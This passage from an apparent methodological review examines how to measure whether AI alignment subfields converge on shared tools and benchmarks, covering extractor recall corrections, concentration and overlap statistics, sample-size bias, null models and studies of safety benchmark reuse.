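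On 1,706 hand-labelled passages, the detector had 74 percent precision and 71 percent recall. Precision was 90 percent in passages that did mention a dataset, so many of the false alarms came from passages that mentioned none. This could distort a comparison of alignment subfields, because agent foundations papers mention few datasets and a detector would have many opportunities to falsely report one.

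Tan and Duan used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an openly available language model, to extract datasets from the sentences around citations. They tested it on the datasets listed in eight published surveys of computer science topics, and it found 47 percent on average and 82 percent at best. Some datasets were missed because the right papers weren't found, and others because the model didn't recognize them in the text.

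The documents and tasks differ, so these results don't show that language models are worse than the older detector, which had an F1 of 0.92. Both projects also used models that newer ones now outperform. Better models would still need a clear definition of what to extract. *OpenDORS* (Druskat and Grunske, 2025) describes SciCat, a project that asked a language model to pick out scientific application software from repository descriptions. In a sample of 60 repositories, 60 percent of the model's selections were wrong, but the human annotators barely agreed with one another. Their kappa was 0.13, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

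### Why methods are harder than software

Software can be identified by its name, which is usually distinctive, and often by a version number, developer or web address. A method such as activation patching has no version or official repository, so the linking step has nothing to link its mentions to. A researcher would have to define each method and decide which variants the definition covers.

Even software and methods are hard to tell apart. Istrate and colleagues' curators struggled to separate "software" from "algorithm" because authors use both words for the same tool. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.64 when they only had to decide whether something was software, and 0.50 when they had to choose among finer categories. The project counted algorithms, which made up 95 of the 1,000 most common strings, as software.

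Many alignment methods have ordinary words for names. "Debate" may mean an oversight protocol or a disagreement between philosophers. In interpretability, "patching" means copying activations, but in computer security, which safety evaluation papers often discuss, it means repairing a vulnerability.

Authors may not name the method at all. Macalaba and colleagues divide dataset mentions into named, descriptive and vague, and the same division works for methods:

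- Named: "We used activation patching."
- Descriptive: "We copied activations from the second run into the first and checked whether the answer changed."
- Vague: "We intervened on the model's internals."

A search for names finds only the first kind. The invented sentence falls between the first two kinds because it contains "patched activations", so a search for the exact phrase "activation patching" would miss it. A language model could recognize the second kind if it had a good definition. Nobody could classify the third kind without reading further.

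Recall may also fall as a method succeeds because, as Ankeny and Leonelli observed, people stop discussing entrenched practices. Even when a method's name is detected correctly, the paper may be reusing the method in name only.

### Other evidence of use

Citations are easier to count than mentions, and may be better evidence for methods that authors describe without naming. But a citation rarely shows which part of the cited paper the authors used, and software citations are incomplete. Mockus cites a study by Schindler and colleagues in which only 22 percent of formal software citations pointed directly to the software, while 70 percent pointed to an article about it. Semantic Scholar, a large academic search engine, had dropped 23 percent of the direct references.

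Extracting web addresses from papers avoids most linking errors because the authors supply the link. Druskat and Grunske extracted repository addresses from about 2.7 million papers and identified 134,352 software projects. This approach misses any paper that names a tool without linking to it, and does not show why the authors included the address. The arXiv papers they searched also stop in 2021, before most experimental alignment research appeared.

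When a paper has published code, its import statements are the most exact source for identifying software. A line that loads the "transformer_lens" package identifies the library whatever the authors call it in the text. Import statements also show general tools such as PyTorch that the authors may not mention. However, researchers may import a package for an experiment they later abandon, and much conceptual work and agent foundations research has no code.

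Dependency records list which software packages rely on which others. Mockus used them to measure reuse across public software because his links from papers were too sparse. Reuse correlated at 0.36 with GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity. Its correlation with citations was 0.05 when he matched repositories to papers that named them, and 0.13 when he used the papers that repositories listed for themselves. Reuse, stars and citations therefore measure different things, and a dependency count cannot show which subfield's papers used a tool.

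In a study of alignment, import statements would be most useful for checking the text extractor. Researchers could take the papers with published code, see which ones have code that imports TransformerLens, and count how many of those the extractor had found.

### Correcting for unequal recall

Such checks matter because an extractor may work better in one subfield than in another. Suppose that 40 percent of papers in each of two subfields use a tool, but authors name it more clearly in the first. The extractor finds 90 percent of these papers in the first subfield and only half in the second. With no false positives, the observed rates are 36 and 20 percent, a 16-point gap even though actual usage is the same.

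The same thing can happen over time. If use stayed at 40 percent while better naming raised recall from 0.5 to 0.9, the observed rate would climb from 20 to 36 percent and look like convergence.

The correction needs two numbers for each subfield. Sensitivity is another word for recall, here the share of papers using the tool that the extractor identifies. Specificity is the share of papers not using it that the extractor correctly leaves out. The observed rate is the true rate times sensitivity, plus the share of non-users times the false positive rate. Solving for the true rate gives:

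corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a specificity of 1, this becomes the observed rate divided by recall, and both subfields return to 40 percent. The full formula is necessary once false positives appear. Here is the same example with a specificity of 0.95:

| | First subfield | Second subfield |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 40% | 40% |
| Recall | 0.9 | 0.5 |
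| Observed rate | 39% | 23% |
| Observed rate divided by recall | 43% | 46% |
| Full correction | 40% | 40% |

Dividing by recall alone would make the second subfield look like the heavier user.

The formula needs sensitivity and specificity measured per paper. Macalaba and colleagues report recall per mention and a specificity of 89 percent per passage, so these figures cannot be used in it together. Precision cannot replace specificity, because it depends on how common the tool is. An extractor with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95 has a precision of 92 percent when 40 percent of papers use the tool, but 43 percent when 4 percent do.

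Researchers would therefore have to label a random sample of papers from each subfield by hand. If 40 percent of papers used a tool, they would need to read about 125 to find 50 that did. If the extractor had found half of those 50, its recall could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.36 to 0.64. An observed rate of 20 percent with no false positives could then correspond to a true rate anywhere between 31 and 55 percent. For rare tools, the formula can give a negative rate, for example when the observed rate is 3 percent and the false positive rate is 5 percent. In a subfield as small as agent foundations, which has 27 papers in the tracker, it would be easier to read them all.

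## Which statistics measure convergence, and when do they mislead?

After correcting the counts, a researcher has a list of each subfield's tools and the number of papers that use each one. Several statistics can reduce such a list to one number, but they can lead to different conclusions about the same data.

Suppose two subfields each publish 100 papers, and each paper uses one tool. In subfield A, 60 papers use the first tool, 30 use the second and 10 use the third. Subfield B uses ten other tools, each in 10 papers. A is close to having a standard tool, B is not, and the two have no tools in common. A good set of statistics should reflect all three facts.

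Papers often use several tools, so the shares of papers that use each tool can add up to more than 1, but the formulas below need shares that add up to exactly 1. One solution is to split each paper equally among its tools, so that a paper with four tools counts as a quarter of a use for each.

### Concentration within a subfield

The simplest measure is the top-k share, the sum of the k largest shares. The top tool has 60 percent of A and 10 percent of B. *The software space of science* reports that the 20 most frequently mentioned programs, led by the statistics package SPSS, account for about 35 percent of the software mentions in its data. The result depends on k. With k = 3, the top-k share of A is 100 percent, and it would still be 100 percent if A's papers were spread almost evenly among those three tools.

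The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the shares are. Economists use it for incomes, and Koch and colleagues used it in a study of machine learning datasets. With n items, and shares p₁ to pₙ numbered from the smallest to the largest, it is:

G = 2 × (1×p₁ + 2×p₂ + … + n×pₙ) / n − (n + 1) / n

A has a Gini coefficient of 0.33 and B has one of 0, because all B's tools are equally popular. But a subfield where every paper used the same tool would also score 0, because there would be no other tool to compare it with. The coefficient also depends on which unused tools are on the list. If B's ten tools were added to A's list with shares of zero, A's coefficient would rise from 0.33 to 0.85.

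The Herfindahl index avoids both problems. It is the sum of the squared shares:

H = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

For A this is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, and for B it is 0.10. Unused tools add nothing, and a subfield with only one tool scores 1. Ecologists use the same sum to measure the diversity of species. Simpson (1949), in *Measurement of Diversity*, pointed out that this sum is the probability that two individuals chosen at random belong to the same group. So two random papers from A have a 46 percent chance of using the same tool.

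The inverse, 1/H, is the effective number of items, meaning the number of equally popular tools that would produce the same index. A has 2.2 effective tools and B has 10. Because the index squares each tool's share, rare tools barely affect it. A's third tool contributes only 0.01, so the index would be a poor way to detect a new tool that is just starting to spread.

| | Subfield A | Subfield B | Both pooled |
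|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the top tool | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Share of the top three | 100% | 30% | 50% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.33 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Herfindahl index | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Effective number of tools | 2.2 | 10 | 7.1 |

In the example, the pooled index of 0.14 does not show that A has nearly standardized and B has not. Someone who saw only that index would infer a field with about seven tools and no standard. Two subfields that both used the same seven tools equally would have almost the same pooled index, despite overlapping completely.

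The reason is that pooling mixes concentration with overlap. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the shares of tool i in two subfields of equal size, then:

pooled H = (H of A + H of B + 2 × the sum of aᵢ × bᵢ) / 4

The last sum is zero when the subfields share no tools, which leaves (0.46 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.14. A study of convergence therefore needs an index for each subfield and a separate measure of overlap.

### Overlap between subfields

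The Jaccard index is the number of tools that both subfields use, divided by the number that at least one of them uses. The sum of the smaller shares also takes popularity into account:

overlap = min(a₁, b₁) + min(a₂, b₂) + … + min(aₙ, bₙ)

Here min means the smaller of the two numbers. The overlap is 0 when two subfields share nothing and 1 when they use the same tools in the same proportions. Both measures are zero for A and B, but they soon part company if B changes:

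| Change in B | Jaccard index | Sum of the smaller shares |
|---|---|---|
| Three papers each try a different one of A's tools | 3/13 = 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Half the papers switch to A's leading tool | 1/13 = 0.08 | 0.50 |

The Jaccard index is higher in the first case, although only three papers have changed. It would also be 0.23 if none had changed and the extractor had wrongly detected A's tools in three of B's papers. The sum of the smaller shares fits the meaning of overlap better and is less sensitive to stray errors. The Jaccard index is still useful when a researcher knows which tools a subfield uses but not how often it uses them.

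### When one subfield is much larger

Pooled adoption rates can mislead because alignment subfields differ in size. If all 657 interpretability papers in the AI Safety Research Tracker used a tool and none of its 27 agent foundations papers did, pooled adoption would be 657 out of 684, or 96 percent. That figure would be accurate, but it would not show that one subfield had never used the tool. Weighting the subfields equally would give an average of 50 percent, which describes neither of them, so a report has to give the two rates separately.

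Changes in the relative sizes of subfields can also create a trend in pooled adoption. Suppose that 60 percent of interpretability papers use a tool every year and no papers in a second subfield do. If interpretability grows from half of the combined papers to nine tenths, pooled adoption rises from 30 to 54 percent, even though the adoption rate within each subfield stays the same.

In *The software space of science*, an index of how narrowly chemistry's software use was concentrated fell from 0.90 to 0.29, at least partly because the mix of chemists in the data changed. Inorganic chemistry, which relies almost exclusively on crystallography software, supplied 95 percent of the chemistry papers in the earliest period but only 10 percent in the latest. Medicinal and biomolecular chemistry, which uses other software, grew from 2 to 47 percent. The same kind of change could distort an index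 for interpretability, which contains several research programmes that may grow at different rates. One remedy is to calculate the index for each programme and combine the results using the same weights every year.

### Small samples look more concentrated

Suppose that researchers in two subfields choose equally among ten tools, so that the true Herfindahl index is 0.10 in both. With N papers, the average result from simply squaring the observed shares is:

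expected H = true H + (1 − true H) / N

This is 0.133 with 27 papers and 0.101 with 657, so agent foundations would appear about a third more concentrated than interpretability only because it has fewer papers.

The bias arises because squaring the shares is equivalent to choosing two papers at random and allowing the same paper to be chosen twice. A paper always uses the same tool as itself. In a sample of 27, one pair in 27 consists of a paper matched with itself. Simpson gave an unbiased estimator that counts only pairs of different papers:

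estimated H = the sum of nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here nᵢ is the number of papers that use tool i. If nine tools have 6, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 users among 27 papers, and a tenth has none, summing the squared shares gives 0.144, whereas Simpson's formula gives 78/702 = 0.111. Simpson's estimator is correct on average but can be wrong in any one sample.

The bias is especially troublesome in a field growing as fast as AI safety. If each of the tracker's 9 safety papers from 2019, 101 from 2023 and 999 from 2026 had used one tool picked at random from the same ten, the expected value of the uncorrected index would fall from 0.20 to 0.109 and then to 0.101. This decline would look like researchers abandoning a shared standard, even though they had never had one.

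Growth has the opposite effect on overlap. Suppose two subfields choose among the same ten tools with equal probability, so their true overlap is 1. Chance makes some tools more popular in one sample than in the other, and each such difference lowers the sum of the smaller shares. The expected overlap is about 0.68 with 27 papers from each subfield and rises to about 0.93 with 657. Two subfields could therefore appear to converge as they grow, even if their true overlap was 1 throughout.

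*Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text* (Evans, Gomez and McFarland, 2016) describes a 1970 index by Price, a historian of science, that measured how quickly citations in different fields became obsolete. Later researchers found that the index, which had seemed to separate the "hard" sciences from the "soft" ones, mostly reflected how fast each field's literature was growing.

If the samples are all the same size, the bias in the measured overlap no longer grows or shrinks with the number of papers. A researcher could repeatedly draw 27 papers at random from each subfield in each period, calculate the overlap each time and report the average. This wastes data from the larger subfields and still underestimates the overlap. The bias can still change if researchers start to spread their work over more tools.

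Any estimate also needs an error bar. For a large sample, Simpson gave this approximation for the variance of the estimator:

variance ≈ (4/N) × (the sum of pᵢ³ − H²)

With A's shares, the standard error is about 0.07 for 27 papers and 0.014 for 657. A rise from 0.46 to 0.55 would be strong evidence of a change in the larger subfield but could easily be chance in the smaller one. The formula requires the true shares, which nobody knows. *Unbiased estimation of sampling variance for Simpson's diversity index* (Tiffeau-Mayer, 2023) gives an unbiased estimator of the variance that needs only the sample, and reports that it outperforms the usual methods by large margins when samples are small.

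These error bars assume that each paper's choice of method is independent, but papers from one team will often use the same tool because the team already has the code. Where a few prolific writers produce much of a subfield's work, as in Kirchner and colleagues' alignment foundations cluster, the uncertainty is much larger than it would be for the same number of independent papers. Resampling whole teams instead of single papers would give more accurate error bars.

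### What counts as a trend

The Herfindahl index doesn't show which tools are popular. Subfield A's index would stay at 0.46 if its researchers replaced all three tools with new ones and used those in the same proportions. One can detect such a change by calculating the overlap between the tools a subfield uses now and those it used a few years earlier. Evans and colleagues suggest that a discipline may have gone through a paradigm shift if its vocabulary is concentrated in two periods, but in different words in each.

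Measuring convergence between two subfields therefore requires at least three series: the concentration of each, and the overlap between them. If B's researchers gradually settled on one of their own ten tools, B's index would rise towards 1 and the pooled index would rise as well, but the overlap with A would stay at zero and the two subfields would be no closer together. If half of them switched to A's leading tool instead, the subfields would move closer together, with the overlap rising to 0.50 and the pooled index to 0.33.

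The choice of time window matters too. Single years are noisy in small subfields, so researchers often combine several. But windows covering 2020 to 2024 and 2021 to 2025 share four of their five years, and so most of their papers. They will look alike even if habits are changing quickly. Windows that don't overlap give a fairer test, although the tracker covers only eight years and would yield few of them.

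### How much overlap would chance produce?

An overlap of 0.40 is hard to interpret without a null model, which estimates the overlap to expect if the division into subfields made no difference. For A and B, one could randomly split all 200 papers into two groups of 100 and calculate the overlap between the groups. Over a thousand repetitions, the average would be about 0.8. The real overlap is zero, so the division between A and B clearly matters. If the papers come from several years, they should be shuffled within each year. Otherwise, a subfield that has grown recently will look distinctive because it uses newer tools.

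Other null models use a formula instead of shuffling. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, compared five areas of AI research using 106,622 conference papers. To judge whether one area cites another unusually often, they divide the observed number of citations by an expected number:

expected citations from i to j = (share of papers in i) × (share of papers in j) × all citations

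The data include 23,135 papers in machine learning, 28,934 in computer vision and 7,280 in natural language processing. By this formula, if researchers cited papers at random, 5.9 percent of all citations would go from machine learning to computer vision and only 1.5 percent from machine learning to natural language processing. A raw count would therefore make machine learning look much closer to computer vision than to natural language processing, simply because computer vision has more papers.

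The details of a null model matter. Li and colleagues describe theirs as preserving the number of citations that each area gives and receives, but their formula uses numbers of papers. If the average vision paper attracts more citations than other papers, the formula will make every other area appear to have a special preference for vision. A study of tools should use numbers of uses:

expected uses of a tool in a subfield = (all uses in the subfield) × (all uses of the tool) / (all uses)

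A's leading tool has 60 uses, all in A. Since A accounts for half of all tool uses, the expected number in A is 30, and the ratio of observed to expected uses is 2. Economists call this ratio "revealed comparative advantage" when they apply it to exports, and *The software space of science* uses it to find the programs in which each discipline specializes. A ratio above 1 means that a discipline uses a program more heavily than science as a whole does.

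### Comparing alignment with the rest of machine learning

A random shuffle can show that two subfields are more alike than they used to be, but it cannot rule out the common-supply explanation. In the worked example, suppose every paper in A and B also uses PyTorch. PyTorch then accounts for half of all uses in each subfield, which raises the overlap from 0 to 0.50 and B's Herfindahl index from 0.10 to 0.28.

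One response is to remove general tools. The ratio of observed to expected use helps identify them if the comparison is with machine learning at large, not just other alignment papers. PyTorch would have a ratio close to 1. If 200 interpretability papers and no others used TransformerLens, its rate of use in interpretability would be about 85 times its rate in all the tracker's conference papers. Researchers could calculate the overlap once with every tool and again with only those whose ratio is well above 1. They should try several cutoffs, because a tool just above the cutoff one year and just below it the next will appear to have fallen out of use.

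The other response is to put a number on the comparison with a control group:

excess convergence = rise in overlap between A and B − average rise in their overlap with the control group

Suppose the overlap between two subfields rises from 0.10 to 0.40. If each subfield's overlap with the control group rises by 0.25 over the same years, the excess is only 0.05, and common supply explains most of the change. Something else must explain most of it if the overlap with the control group rises by only 0.05, which leaves an excess of 0.25.

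The result depends on the quality of the control group. The tracker classifies tens of thousands of papers as general capabilities research, but many concern images or robots, and researchers in those areas have less reason to adopt a new language model. If their papers made up the control group, common supply could look like convergence specific to alignment. The control papers should therefore come from the same years and conferences as the alignment samples, study similar kinds of models, and match the samples in number. They should also go through the same extractor, with its errors measured separately.

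The comparison can also understate convergence. If researchers throughout machine learning begin to use a library that interpretability researchers built, overlap with the control group will rise, and the formula will subtract a real success of alignment research as though it were common supply. Checking who built each shared tool and which group used it first would help separate these cases.

### A study of words

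Evans and colleagues used related statistics to ask which disciplines have a paradigm in Kuhn's sense. They took a 5 percent random sample of articles from 1991 to 2011 in the Web of Science, a database of publications, and analysed the titles and abstracts. Their 167,959 papers covered physics, chemistry, biology, mathematics, economics, psychology, sociology and political science. They divided the papers into seven three-year periods and calculated three measures:

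- Consensus is the concentration of a discipline's vocabulary. They calculate the entropy of the words, −Σ p log p, where p is each word's share of the text. They then divide it by the largest value possible for that number of distinct words and subtract the result from 1.
- Stability is the similarity between the word counts of one period and the next. They measure it with cosine similarity, which multiplies the two counts for each word, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two lists as vectors.
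- Rapid discovery is the turnover of vocabulary. It is 1 minus the same similarity, calculated from whether each word appears at all instead of how often.

They expected a discipline with a paradigm to have a stable core of common words and a rapidly changing fringe of rare ones. The natural sciences did score higher than the social sciences on all three measures. Across the eight disciplines, consensus was closely related to stability (R² = 0.95) and less closely to rapid discovery (R² = 0.69). Unexpectedly, chemistry had the fastest turnover, ahead of physics and mathematics, and economics had a more stable core than biology.

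The consensus measure would need changing before anyone used it on tools. It correctly ranks A (0.18) above B (0). But a subfield that divided its papers equally between two tools would also score 0, because the measure compares each subfield with an even spread over the tools it already uses. The Gini coefficient has the same weakness, but the Herfindahl index of such a subfield would be 0.50.

Sample size is a more serious concern. The physics sample for 2009 to 2011 had 983,417 words, and the sociology sample had 58,416. Physics and chemistry had by far the largest samples, while sociology and political science had the smallest, so the ranking by consensus partly follows the ranking by sample size. Evans and colleagues got similar results with broader samples of each discipline, but samples with equal numbers of words would be a better check.

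*Corpus size strongly matters when analysing word frequency distributions* (Koplenig, 2024) shows how large this effect can be. It re-examines another study's finding that languages that pack more information into their words also pack meanings more densely. In translations of the New Testament into 828 languages, the correlation was 0.71, but it became −0.23 when Koplenig controlled for text length. This is a good reason not to compare such measures between samples of very different sizes, though it doesn't prove that Evans and colleagues' ranking is wrong.

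Evans and colleagues judged their measures partly by whether these reproduced the usual ranking of disciplines from hard to soft. Kindel (2019), in *Measuring paradigmaticness*, a set of slides for a Princeton reading group, questioned treating that ranking as ground truth. He also asked whether titles and abstracts reveal the substance of research or only its presentation. This second doubt applies even more to alignment methods, which often appear only in the body of a paper.

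Evans and colleagues compared each discipline only with its own past. In *Using text analysis to quantify the similarity and evolution of scientific disciplines*, Dias, Gerlach and colleagues (2017) compared pairs of disciplines and found that, on average, the similarity of their language had not changed over several decades. Rising overlap between the vocabularies of alignment subfields would therefore depart from the usual pattern.

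### A study of software

*The software space of science* (2026) is closer to what a study of alignment would need, because it counts tools. It covers 1.3 million papers from 2004 to 2021, 22 broad disciplines and the 520 most-mentioned programs. The researchers linked two programs when the same disciplines tended to specialize in both, then used an algorithm to sort the network into eight communities. One contains general computing and statistics software, another contains programs for laboratory instruments, and several others contain software for different kinds of genetics.

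For each discipline, they took the programs with a ratio above 1 and calculated how concentrated these were among the eight communities. They did this for rolling five-year windows and took the median in each of three groups of disciplines:

| Group | Herfindahl index, 2004–2008 | Herfindahl index, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural and health sciences | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Physical and technical sciences | 0.66 | 0.78 |
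| Social sciences and humanities | 0.78 | 0.94 |

Concentration rose in all three groups, but the gaps between them persisted. The Jaccard index between each discipline's specialized programs in one window and those in the next also rose, so disciplines were keeping more of these programs over time. Most disciplines seem to have settled into their own sets of tools, but the study did not measure whether those sets were becoming more alike.

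Unlike the 0.46 in the worked example, the index in this study counts how many specialized programs fall into each community, regardless of how many papers use them. A discipline in which nearly every paper used the same program could still have a low index if its less popular specialized programs were spread over several communities.

Some of the rise in stability may also be an artefact. Consecutive windows share four years of papers, which raises the Jaccard index in every period. If later windows contain more papers, fewer programs will cross the cutoff of 1 by chance, and the index will rise even if researchers' habits stay the same. The software mentions come mainly from biomedical research, so the social sciences may look narrower than they are.

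The researchers offer two explanations for the growing stability. Disciplines may have found effective tools and built up expertise in using them, or they may be stuck with early choices because switching has become too difficult. The researchers cannot tell from their data which explanation is right, so they suggest linking changes in tools to scientific outcomes, for example by testing whether disciplines with more stable tools produce more reproducible findings.

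## Do safety evaluation papers reuse the same benchmarks and software?

Researchers have published hundreds of safety benchmarks. To measure concentration or overlap, we would need to know how many papers use each one, but Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmark of Benchmarks* that there is no central record of this. They and others have instead counted citations, GitHub stars and the benchmarks that companies name when they release a model. These counts suggest that a small core of benchmarks gets a lot of attention while most get little, but they don't show whether safety researchers are converging.

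### The machine learning baseline

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the practice of organizing machine learning research around benchmarks to the late 1980s, when funding for AI had shrunk. The US government pushed the field towards measurable progress on tasks of military and commercial interest, and researchers began to judge a method by its predictive accuracy on a shared dataset. On the ladder of sharing, this gave them a common benchmark and a common standard for accepting results at the same time. Koch and Peterson argue that this approach helped the field grow quickly but discouraged researchers from exploring alternatives to ever-larger deep learning models.

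*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch et al., 2021) measured dataset use from 2015 to 2020. It found that researchers working on the same task were concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets, many of them borrowed from other tasks. A few elite institutions had produced much of the data the field used.

Both studies are too old to describe current safety evaluation. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues reviewed 144 open datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models in *SafetyPrompts*, and only 9 of them date from 2020 or earlier. The two older studies are still useful as a baseline. If machine learning communities tend to concentrate on a few datasets anyway, rising concentration in safety evaluation would not need an explanation specific to alignment.

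A more recent study also found high concentration, but among the institutions that make benchmarks. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, used a public registry of language model benchmarks, some of them about safety. They gave each benchmark a weight:

weight = log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + GitHub stars)

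When each benchmark's weight was divided equally among the institutions behind it, the institutions' totals had a Gini coefficient of 0.89, indicating a very unequal distribution.

This doesn't mean that researchers use only a few benchmarks, because the logarithms greatly reduce differences in popularity. A benchmark with 2,000 citations and 1,000 stars gets only about two and a half times the weight of one with 20 citations and 10 stars. Much of the inequality is therefore probably because some institutions helped make many benchmarks, while most helped make one or two. The affiliations are also uncertain, because a language model supplied them and nobody merged different spellings of the same institution.

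Cebrian and colleagues also simulated how influence becomes concentrated, and found that concentration fell when new benchmarks entered faster. Röttger and colleagues' review includes 43 safety datasets from 2023 and 59 from 2024. If the simulation is right, this rapid growth would work against any tendency to settle on a standard set.

### Which safety benchmarks do researchers cite?

Chu and colleagues studied benchmarks for jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules, prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model reads, and hallucination is when a model confidently states something false. They searched two academic search engines and kept 31 papers that introduced benchmarks between 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 1 November 2024. Of these, 12 covered jailbreaks, 6 prompt injection and 13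 hallucination.

The comparison group was 382 other papers on the same three problems, taken from four reading lists on GitHub. The benchmark papers were on those lists too, so both groups consist of fairly visible research and neither represents ordinary safety papers.

The main measure of adoption was citation density, the average number of citations per day since a paper's release, excluding self-citations. Benchmark papers did not differ significantly from the other papers in citation density, although their code had more GitHub stars.

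Benchmarks with more prominent authors tended to have a higher citation density, which had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the highest h-index on the author list. (A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each.) Measures of code quality and maintenance were not significantly correlated with adoption.

Papers with runnable code had a significantly higher citation density than papers with no accessible code (p = 0.004). The same was true of papers whose code ran without changes (p = 0.005), but not of papers whose code needed changes. Chu and colleagues conclude that researchers reward code that works, even when it is badly written.

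The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Both significant results compare working code with no code at all. Chu and colleagues found no significant difference between code that ran and code that failed, but only three benchmarks had code that failed, so the comparison could hardly have detected one. Popularity could also lead to working code, since users of a popular benchmark report bugs and its authors have more reason to fix them. Chu and colleagues say that their correlations, including those with author prominence, do not establish causes.

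It is also unclear how well citations measure how much a benchmark is used. The study's two proxies, citations per day and GitHub stars per day, correlate only moderately (0.47). In Mockus's study of public software, citations were almost unrelated to reuse. The simplest improvement would be to read a random sample of the citing papers and count how many ran the benchmark.

The study also cannot show what has happened since November 2024, and most of the safety papers in the AI Safety Research Tracker appeared after that. Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools. The three problems in the study cover only some of what can go wrong with agents.

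The catalogue *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) puts only 7 of its 195 benchmarks in its "Popular" tier, but this doesn't show how many papers use them. A claim that 94 percent of 2,847 safety papers rely on six benchmarks circulated in January 2026 but is unverified.

### Do two papers that name a benchmark run the same code?

Chu and colleagues also tried to run each of the 31 benchmarks. Two doctoral researchers worked separately on a server with four powerful graphics processors. They followed the authors' instructions and gave up on a benchmark if it did not work after four hours. When their results differed, the team kept the better one. The percentages they report correspond to these counts:

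| Result | Benchmark papers |
|---|---|
| Ran without changes | 12 |
| Ran after changes | 9 |
| Had code that did not run | 3 |
| Had no public code to run | 7 |

Chu and colleagues report that 39 percent of benchmark repositories run without modification. That is 12 of all 31 papers, including the seven with no public code. Among the 24 with code, half ran without changes. Chu and colleagues also write that 61 percent of repositories require modifications, but this figure includes repositories that failed and papers with no public code, as well as the nine repositories that needed changes.

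The usual problems were incompatible versions of software libraries and file paths that did not exist on the testers' machine. Debugging and running a working benchmark took about two hours on average. Only 16 percent of the papers came with a flawless installation guide. Later benchmarks were no more likely to run than earlier ones, although two of the four half-year groups contained only two or three benchmarks.

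These failures affect standardization as well as convenience. Suppose a benchmark calls OpenAI's models through the company's Python library without specifying a version. Version 1.0 of that library changed how programs must call it, so older benchmark code stopped working. One team might install the old library, while another rewrites the calls and changes a default setting along the way. Both will report results on the same benchmark, and readers can't easily tell that the two teams ran different code.

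Whether a benchmark's code runs can depend on the user. Judging by their agreement scores, the testers disagreed on whether the code ran for 2 of the 24 benchmarks, even though they used the same server and instructions. Researchers elsewhere would have different machines and might give up sooner.

If a growing number of papers named the same benchmark, that would be evidence of convergence but not of standardization. Standardization would also require the benchmark's developers to specify exact software versions and its users to report what they changed.

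### What companies highlight and what they use

AI companies and academic researchers choose benchmarks for different reasons. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected the benchmarks that 11 developers mentioned when announcing 139 model releases in 2025. The resulting dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, contains 231 benchmarks.

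Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2 percent) appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 89 (38.5 percent) in only one release. About 7 percent appeared in the announcements of more than five of the 11 developers. The most popular, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8 percent of announcements, the tenth most popular in 24.5 percent and the fifteenth in 16 percent. The industry therefore shares a small core of benchmarks, and most of the others are rarely repeated. Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results, including some of the rarely repeated ones.

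None of the 231 benchmarks addresses safety. Baack and colleagues left out model cards, the technical documents in which developers usually report safety results, because they were studying how companies advertise models to the public. The 63.2 percent figure therefore does not measure how often safety benchmarks are reused, but it does show that companies highlight different tests even for abilities on which they openly compete.

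GPQA Diamond, one of the most popular benchmarks in the dataset, was created to support experiments on scalable oversight. It consists of science questions that non-experts struggle to answer even with internet access. Model developers now report it mainly as a test of knowledge and reasoning. Counting benchmark names would therefore record shared use between oversight researchers and model developers, even though they use the questions for different purposes.

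Röttger and colleagues looked for safety results in the technical reports, blog posts and model cards for the 50 highest-ranked entries on a popular chatbot leaderboard in July 2024. These entries came from 29 model releases. Only 16 of the releases reported any quantitative safety evaluation, and 13 reported results on at least one open safety dataset.

Those 13 releases used 14 open datasets between them, six of which appeared only once. The most common was TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods, which appeared in eight releases. BBQ, which tests for social bias, appeared in six, and no other dataset appeared in more than three. TruthfulQA and BBQ together account for between 37 and 40 percent of the reported uses. This shows some concentration, but developers often presented TruthfulQA as a test of capability, so part of its popularity may have little to do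 with safety.

Private data were almost as common as open datasets. Of the 16 releases with safety results, 11 used undisclosed data, and three of those reported results on no other data. An outside study of reuse couldn't tell whether two companies had used the same private test from the same contractor or different ones.

Interviews with benchmark developers suggest why companies rely on private tests. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews, held between November 2025 and January 2026, with five people who had built safety benchmarks. Four of them worked in industry at the time. The participants said they did not use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. Those with industry experience described internal tests based on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback, which helped their companies make decisions about particular products.

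They also knew little about what had happened to the benchmarks they published. One had put a benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and presented it at a conference, but did not know whether anyone had adopted it. Another said it was unclear what should follow from a good or bad score. If this is typical, safety evaluation lacks results that everyone accepts as progress, which benchmarking has provided in the rest of machine learning.

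Five people recruited through professional networks and social media are not enough to estimate how common these practices are, but their answers are consistent with the heavy use of private data in model releases. They also show why company practice is a poor guide to research papers. Academics need tests that reviewers recognize and other groups can repeat, while a company deciding whether to release a product may care more about what its own users do and does not need anyone else to run the same test.

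### Reuse under different names

Many benchmarks contain the same material, although the counts so far treat each one as separate. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 safety datasets published in 2024 (58 percent) took at least some of their entries from older datasets, up from 10 of 43 (23 percent) in 2023. Ten of the 2024 datasets took all of their entries from older ones.

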